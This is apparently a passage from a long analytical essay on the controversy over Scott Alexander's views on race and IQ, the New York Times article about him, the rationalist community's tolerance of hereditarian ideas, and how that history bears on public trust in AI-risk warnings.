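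The surveys are weaker evidence than Alexander made them sound. In 1987, the psychologist Mark Snyderman and the political scientist Stanley Rothman surveyed about a thousand members of American scholarly associations, mostly in psychology, education and testing, and 661 replied. On the Black–white gap, 45% chose a mixture of genes and environment and 15% chose environment alone, which is the three-to-one ratio Alexander cited. But 24% thought there was too little evidence to decide, and most of the others did not answer. Alexander wrote that the survey seemed to show "most expert scientists in the field" agreeing with Murray, though fewer than half had chosen the mixture. Critics also object that many respondents worked on testing or education and had no special knowledge of what causes differences between groups.

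Heiner Rindermann, David Becker and Thomas Coyle carried out the later survey online in 2013 and 2014, mainly among researchers who had published on intelligence and related subjects. At most 102 people answered any question, a small minority of those invited. Self-selection may have skewed the results, since people with strong opinions are more likely to complete a long questionnaire on a controversial topic. Rindermann and his colleagues also found that male and conservative respondents gave genes more weight, so the result depends partly on who replied. This appears to be the same survey that Steve Sailer wrote about in the post Alexander linked to in his 2014 email, in which case Alexander had known about it for seven years by 2021.

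Alexander leaves his opinion vague in the review, but he does not deny the genetic explanation. People had already accused him of cowardice for avoiding the question, so if he thought the explanation was false, he had strong reason to say so.

### The case for Metz

In the 2024 interview, ZMD called the passage "a pretty sleazy guilt-by-association attempt" and asked whether Metz knew that a person can quote a writer on one subject without sharing all his opinions. Metz agreed that this was possible but added, "It's also true that what I wrote was true," and said readers could interpret it as they wished. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed these subjects and that there was a lot of "dancing around those areas". The story had "a whole lot of reporting" behind it, he said, some of which he had not printed. He found it ironic that people who believed in discussing everything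 thought he should not have discussed this.

Metz did not describe the unprinted reporting. One commenter assumed that he had interviewed many people who knew Alexander and decided whom to trust. That is plausible, and reporters often know things they can't attribute. But nobody outside the Times can check it, and Metz did not say that he had seen the 2014 email.

The best argument for the article, which David Mathers made in a comment on Thorstad's essay, is that it left readers with roughly correct beliefs. Mathers had once liked Alexander's writing a great deal but had gradually soured on it over this subject. He thought readers would conclude that Alexander was highly sceptical of feminism and social justice, that his followers included white nationalists, and that he was sympathetic to the idea that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Mathers thought all of this was true and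 fairly obvious to anyone who had followed the blog closely. He criticised the many people who called the article a smear before checking. But he defended only the accuracy of the impression, and left open whether Metz had created it "in a fair way".

Some commenters under the interview accused Alexander of misleading people too. Metz never wrote that Alexander believed in genetic differences between races, and Alexander did not deny believing in them in his statement. The commenters argued that both men had arranged true facts to lead readers to a conclusion. Another compared Alexander's indignation to that of a man who is cheating on his girlfriend and gets angry that she suspects him on flimsy evidence.

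Alexander's statement was at least as misleading as the Murray passage. A reader who had only the statement would probably have concluded that he rejected Murray's views on race, especially since he called them "offensive". But this does not make the passage any fairer, since Metz published first and Alexander had no obligation to reveal a private opinion.

### Can a true implication be unfair?

Much of the argument is about whether it is fair to suggest something true by citing evidence that doesn't support it. One of Metz's critics said that "The moon is round, so a cat has 212 bones" is a bad argument no matter how many bones a cat has. A defender replied that the passage was an insinuation, not a formal argument, and that Metz's evidence was merely unconvincing. The defender thought that giving weak evidence was a minor sin if the convincing evidence was confidential.

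A more sophisticated defence of the article is that Alexander may have spent years hinting at hereditarian views in ways he could always explain away. Each hint would then look innocent by itself, and a reporter who wanted to show the pattern could cite only weak examples. But this assumes a deliberate strategy that the email does not prove. It also doesn't fit the 2016 post very well, because Murray was a well-known supporter of a basic income, which gave Alexander a straightforward reason to mention him there. And if Metz had found a pattern, he could have described it as one.

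Other defenders worried that strict standards would protect influential people from scrutiny. One of Metz's critics had argued that a newspaper should leave out a taboo opinion if it has no room for the caveats its author attached, since a one-line summary is bound to sound worse than the original. Defenders replied that this rule would put some true facts about important people off limits. That is a sound objection to leaving the opinion out, but Metz could have mentioned the basic income in half a sentence.

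The other dispute is about the word "aligned". One commenter thought there was "zero daylight" between Murray and Alexander on race and IQ, and asked for a single position that Murray holds and Alexander doesn't. It is hard to name one on the cause of the gap. In *The Bell Curve*, Murray and his co-author Richard Herrnstein wrote that both genes and environment probably had something to do with it, and declined to say how much each contributed. Alexander's "probably partially correct" is very close to that. An opponent replied that the book was notorious largely for the policies Herrnstein and Murray attached to their claims, and that Alexander had never called for an end to welfare programmes.

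The opponent also compared Alexander to a hypothetical writer in Alabama who reads the research and quietly concludes that humans are warming the planet. She agrees with Al Gore and Greta Thunberg about the main fact, but a local newspaper would be wrong to report that she had aligned herself with them, because she has not publicly joined their side and may disagree with them about what to do.

The distinction matters because aligning oneself with somebody is normally a public act. The passage led readers to believe that Alexander held hereditarian views and that he had taken Murray's side on race in a blog post. The email later supported the first belief, but the 2016 post contradicts the second. Mathers is right that readers got a fairly accurate idea of Alexander's opinions, but they got a false one of what he had been willing to say in public. That is a significant error to make about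 someone who had tried hard to keep his opinion private.

The Murray passage was therefore unfair, even though what it implied about Alexander's beliefs was largely right. If people who knew Alexander had told Metz what he thought about race and IQ, Metz could have reported it and attributed it to them, anonymously if necessary. Alexander would then have had to confirm the claim, deny it or refuse to comment. Instead, Metz made an accusation that Alexander could rebut by reprinting one paragraph about a trucker in Kentucky.

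## What the episode shows about the rationalist community

Many critics worry less about Alexander's own opinions than about his thousands of readers. Rationalists like to judge a claim separately from who makes it and what would happen if people believed it, a habit they call decoupling. Critics think this habit shielded racists looking for an audience from criticism, and they see the email as a sign that the community's favourite writer contributed to the problem.

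Thorstad's essay on Alexander is the fourth in a series that traces human biodiversity through the writings and events of people connected with rationalism and effective altruism. His subjects include Manifest, a yearly forecasting conference popular with rationalists. In a comment listing speakers he objects to, Thorstad wrote that the organisers invited the conservative writer Richard Hanania in 2023 and changed his talk to a book signing after protests. They invited him back as a special guest in 2024, when Yarvin hosted an unofficial afterparty. Cremieux, a pseudonymous writer who defends national IQ estimates, spoke in 2025 and 2026. People can listen to a speaker without agreeing, but the organisers knew about the objections by 2024 and went ahead anyway.

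Some readers of the series objected that Thorstad never argues the hereditarian claims are false. He doesn't need to if his subject is what the community tolerates, but readers who think the claims might be true will want to know why tolerating them is wrong. Others found him careless. He wrote that Project Prevention, a charity that pays drug users to be sterilised or use long-term contraception, was sliding into "open Eugenics" because it wanted to work in Haiti. A commenter pointed out that 61% of its clients were white and that its founder had spent years caring for unwanted children. Mathers agreed that the founder's motives were not eugenic, but thought Thorstad was right to worry about why Alexander supported the charity.

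Matrice Jacobine gave the most personal testimony, in a comment under a link to Thorstad's essay. Jacobine was active in rationalist circles from 2018 to 2020, including the Culture War Thread, a political discussion on the blog's Reddit forum, and drifted away around the time of the quarrel with the Times. Jacobine especially remembered a regular with an openly antisemitic username explaining how the alt-right could recruit rationalists. White nationalism, this person wrote, doesn't appeal to people who think the same moral rules apply to everyone, but arguments about race and IQ can, because people can accept them without giving up that principle. Of those who accept them, "some stay there and never leave", but most drift towards racial loyalty. Jacobine thought rationalists were so proud of decoupling that they couldn't recognise bad faith even when somebody boasted of it.

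The comment shows that at least one white nationalist saw Alexander's readers as potential recruits and thought IQ was the way to reach them. It doesn't show that the method worked, and recruiters tend to believe their own methods are effective.

### "Kolmogorov Complicity"

In October 2017 Alexander published *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning*, about what people should do with opinions they can't safely express. He was replying to Aaronson's *The Kolmogorov option*, which recommended following the example of Andrey Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician who said what the authorities wanted about politics, pursued the truth in everything else, and used his position to protect other scientists. Alexander argued that this approach has hidden drawbacks.

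Alexander imagined a world in which every government and university suddenly insists that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing important depends on the claim, so keeping quiet seems harmless. But nobody can admit that it is a pretence, so curious people assume it is sincere, notice that it's wrong and try to correct it. The authorities punish them, and then punish the schools that taught them to ask questions. Movements with too many of these dissenters also lose credibility.

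Alexander thought keeping quiet was still better than nothing, but he thought people who understood the situation should also build a "whisper network". Its members would privately tell younger doubters which heresies might be true and which were dangerous to mention. They might also "occasionally let themselves be seen associating with slightly heretical positions" so that doubters could find them. Otherwise, they would keep quiet and do good work in their own fields.

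Alexander did not mention race in the post, but he had behaved much like this when he confided in Brennan in 2014. He also worried in the post that someone might hack a heretic's "private email ten years later". His own email to Brennan became public after seven years, without a hack.

Critics can reasonably read the post as Alexander's defence of what he did in the email. It is weaker evidence of an organised effort to spread hereditarian views, because he was writing about heresies in general. He also thought a whisper network might be the only place to learn that a heresy was "completely wrong", since people couldn't debate it properly in public.

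The parable leaves out what makes race and IQ difficult, which is that people disagree about whether the heresy is true and whether spreading it does harm. Alexander invented an orthodoxy that was obviously false and a heresy that hurt nobody. The first commenter pointed out that anyone can see that lightning comes before thunder, and that the false belief is useless to society.

Aaronson drew a different lesson in 2021. He wrote that he disagreed with the rationalists most deeply about their urge to build "walled gardens" for saying risky things, because anything a person says to a dozen people might as well be public. Alexander's 2014 email became public although he had sent it to only one person.

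### One writer and thousands of readers

The community's defenders don't deny that racists took part. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that Alexander should have banned the Nazis in his comment section long ago. But Smith had seen no evidence that their ideas had caught on among rationalists, who seemed to him mostly uninterested in politics. He admitted he had only anecdotes for this. He also considered Alexander a conservative, at least by San Francisco standards, which makes Smith more credible than a fan would be.

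Defenders also say that letting people discuss an idea is different from endorsing it. In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Susannah Black Roberts, an editor at the Christian magazine Plough, called many of the people in the Times article her "worst enemies" and argued that some rationalists' view of human beings undermines human sacredness. But she objected to Metz's use of guilt by association and doubted that he could have explained why Nick Land was wrong. She wanted even Land to be able to write, so that others could understand and answer his ideas.

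This is a good defence of reading neoreactionaries but a weaker defence of the comment section, because a host can discuss an idea without giving its promoters a permanent place to recruit.

Smith also tried to estimate how many people in the technology industry read the blog. The San Francisco Bay Area had about 387,000 technology workers, and about 8,000 people had answered Alexander's 2020 survey. Even if the blog had four times as many regular readers as survey respondents, and all of them worked in Bay Area technology, they would be only 8.3% of those workers. Only about 40% of respondents worked with computers. Most readers of a blog don't fill in its surveys, so the number of regular readers is uncertain, but Smith had allowed for a large error.

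Influence also depends on who the readers are. Greer wrote at The Scholar's Stage that he thought rationalists had far less influence in Silicon Valley than the Times implied. Yet he approvingly quoted Elizabeth Spiers's description of the blog as influential in "a small but powerful corner of the tech industry". In 2024, Metz gave ZMD an example of the blog's reach, saying it had just appeared in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

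### Is rationalism a gateway to extremism?

Aaronson jokingly called the gateway thesis "100% correct", in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considered the benefit worth the risk. He also argued that rationalism can lead people away from extremism, because it teaches them that they can recognize a mainstream error without adopting a whole rival worldview. He wrote that Alexander, by taking right-wing views seriously, had persuaded some readers not to vote for Trump.

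Jacobine's story is a problem for this argument. If white nationalists were deliberately steering newcomers towards one bad idea, the risk was greater than the ordinary risk of independent thought.

Piper had suggested that Metz test the thesis with the blog's reader surveys. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019) covered 8,171 participants, and its *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) covered 8,043. Each year about 7,000 of them let Alexander share their answers, which anyone could download. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) included questions about where readers stood on the political spectrum and which political philosophy they most identified with.

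In January 2020 a commenter compared the respondents' choices for the Democratic presidential nomination with national polls:

| Candidate | Blog survey | National polls |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yang | 26% | 4% |
| Bernie Sanders | 19% | 20% |
| Elizabeth Warren | 18% | 15% |
| Pete Buttigieg | 10% | 7% |
| Tulsi Gabbard | 9% | 2% |
| Joe Biden | 6% | 28% |

The comparison is rough, because the polls covered likely Democratic primary voters and Alexander asked all his readers. Republican readers could also name a favourite Democrat, which may explain some of Gabbard's support. Still, these do not look like the preferences of a mainly far-right readership.

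*2022 Survey Results* reports that in a small survey of LessWrong users, 33.9% of those who answered called themselves libertarians, 27.3% liberals and 16.4% social democrats. Only three of about 165 people, or 1.8%, called themselves reactionaries. The organiser reported a mistake in setting up the question, and LessWrong's users are not the same people as the blog's readers. But even a share that small would have been about 145 of the 8,043 people who took the blog's 2020 survey, easily enough to be conspicuous in a comment section.

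These figures don't measure whether the blog changed anyone's mind. Far-right readers may have already held those views and come because few other places had opponents who would argue politely. Readers who moved to the right may have left for other sites, and people like Jacobine left because the far right put them off. Comparing new readers with old ones would not solve this, since the old ones are those who chose to stay. In another Slate Star Codex survey, Alexander asked readers whether the blog had contributed in a major way to various changes in their lives. This is a more direct test of the blog's influence, but people are poor judges of what changed their politics.

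A proper test would follow people from before they found the blog and compare them with similar people who never read it. Without such a test, both the gateway thesis and Aaronson's claim about the way out are unproven.

### The Hanania review

Since 2021 Alexander has written more openly about race and IQ. In 2024, on Astral Codex Ten, he reviewed Hanania's *The Origins of Woke*, a book against American civil rights law. He agreed with much of the criticism of the law but not with Hanania's claim that it had created "woke" culture. He pointed out that laws from 1964 and 1991 could hardly explain a cultural change that came between 2010 and 2015.

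Alexander also thought Hanania had avoided an obvious question, which was why Black Americans are underrepresented in so many jobs if employers do not discriminate. He listed four common answers: racism today, the effects of past racism, culture, and a partly genetic difference in IQ. He thought none of them was "great" and that most people believed in a vague mixture of all four. He read another of Hanania's essays as implying that "race realism", a term for hereditarian views, was probably true but that people shouldn't discuss it.

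Alexander added in brackets that he sympathised with some of these positions and placed "medium probability on some weak forms of them". He also opposed exposing people who held them, because he thought people should be free to hide beliefs that would get them punished.

"Medium probability" is vaguer than the 2014 email's "probably partially correct", but Mathers was right that the two aren't very different. The review makes it hard to argue that Alexander had abandoned the opinion in the email or was still hiding it completely.

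A forum commenter, huw, asked why Alexander's review of Hanania's book ended by discussing Hanania's motives but never mentioned his "past and recent racism". The complaint is fair, because Hanania's attitude to race bears on whether readers should trust his account of civil rights law. Alexander did check one of the book's stories, about racial harassment at a Tesla factory. He found that Hanania had left out evidence of threats and racist drawings, and warned readers that other parts of the book might be one-sided too.

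### Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates

In a January 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended the work of Richard Lynn, a psychologist who had estimated the average IQ of every country. Lynn's estimates ranged from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. Alexander argued that anti-racists should find them reassuring. If genes alone explained the gap between Black and white Americans, he reasoned, people in Malawi should score about the same as Black Americans, whose average is around 85. Lynn's estimate for Malawi was 25 points lower, which Alexander took to suggest that hunger, parasites and poor schooling matter a great deal.

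As Alexander said, this counts only against the view that genes explain everything, which almost nobody holds. He was less careful when he wrote that people who insisted on a score in the 80s for Malawi would have to accept a genetic explanation. His critics could reply that nobody had measured Malawi's score well enough to know.

His second argument was that someone with an IQ of 60 and no other disability can seem quite normal. He credited this point to Emil Kirkegaard, who had reposted the 2014 email, and joked that people with such scores could do simple jobs like "writing for the New York Times".

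Readers objected to both the data and the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, Alexander printed Bob Jacobs's comment that Lynn had edited *Mankind Quarterly*, a white supremacist journal, and had called himself a racist. Alexander replied, "No contesting any of this." A later commenter said that Lynn had spoken conditionally, saying that if believing in genetic differences between races made someone a scientific racist, then he was one.

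The population researcher Lyman Stone made the best objection. Most Malawians are subsistence farmers, who have to plan carefully, and an average of 60 would mean many scored 45 or even 30. Alexander admitted that this gave him pause, and suggested that IQ stops predicting practical ability at such low levels. He also conceded that he should have stressed how badly the tests may work for people with little schooling. But he still thought later research had confirmed Lynn's general results, citing, among other things, a paper by people he described as affiliated with Lynn and scientific racism. In *National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid* (2025), Stone called the estimates "neither robust nor reliable".

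Defenders can point out that Alexander published his critics, conceded several points and used Lynn's figures to argue for better nutrition and schools. Critics reply that he trusted a source with a known racist agenda and gave it a large new audience. Both are right. Alexander was open to correction, but he still made a doubtful body of work seem more respectable than it was.

### The argument reaches AI

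The Times article linked the rationalists to AI companies. Aaronson complained that Metz made the fear of dangerous AI sound sinister. He also objected that the article called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, a "self-described AI researcher" without adding that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credited him with a central role in AI safety.

After the Lynn posts, one reader worried about the opposite effect, that Alexander would damage the cause. Commenting on the follow-up at Astral Codex Ten, the reader argued that someone who expected AI to destroy the world should not take sides in an unrelated controversy, because if people came to see worry about AI as right-wing, a consensus on controlling it might become impossible. Others replied that Alexander was just following his curiosity and had no talent for political calculation, or that he might encourage people on the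 left to speak more freely. Neither reply removes the risk, since other people can use what he writes in ways he didn't intend, even if his motives are honest.

In September 2026, the software engineer Ian Duncan raised the question of trust more directly in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan (2026) began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan argued that to judge such warnings, the public has to understand the subculture behind the loudest of them. He wrote that this subculture had incubated race science and "an affection for autocracy", among other things, and that its alumni, whom he called a social scene rather than a secret society, now staff AI companies and safety institutes.

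Coxon's post got more than a hundred million views within a day, by Duncan's account, and more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. So the community's reputation had not stopped politicians from listening, though the reader in 2025 had feared it might. But they were responding to a resignation from a leading AI company, and their reaction doesn't show how many people the association with the community had put off.

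Most people can't check technical arguments about AI, so they can reasonably ask who is making them and how good those people's judgement has been. But Alexander's opinion of race and IQ is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and Coxon had spent three years helping to train large models. The community's history is more relevant to claims that rest mainly on personal judgement, such as estimates of the chance of extinction, than to what researchers have observed in their own work.
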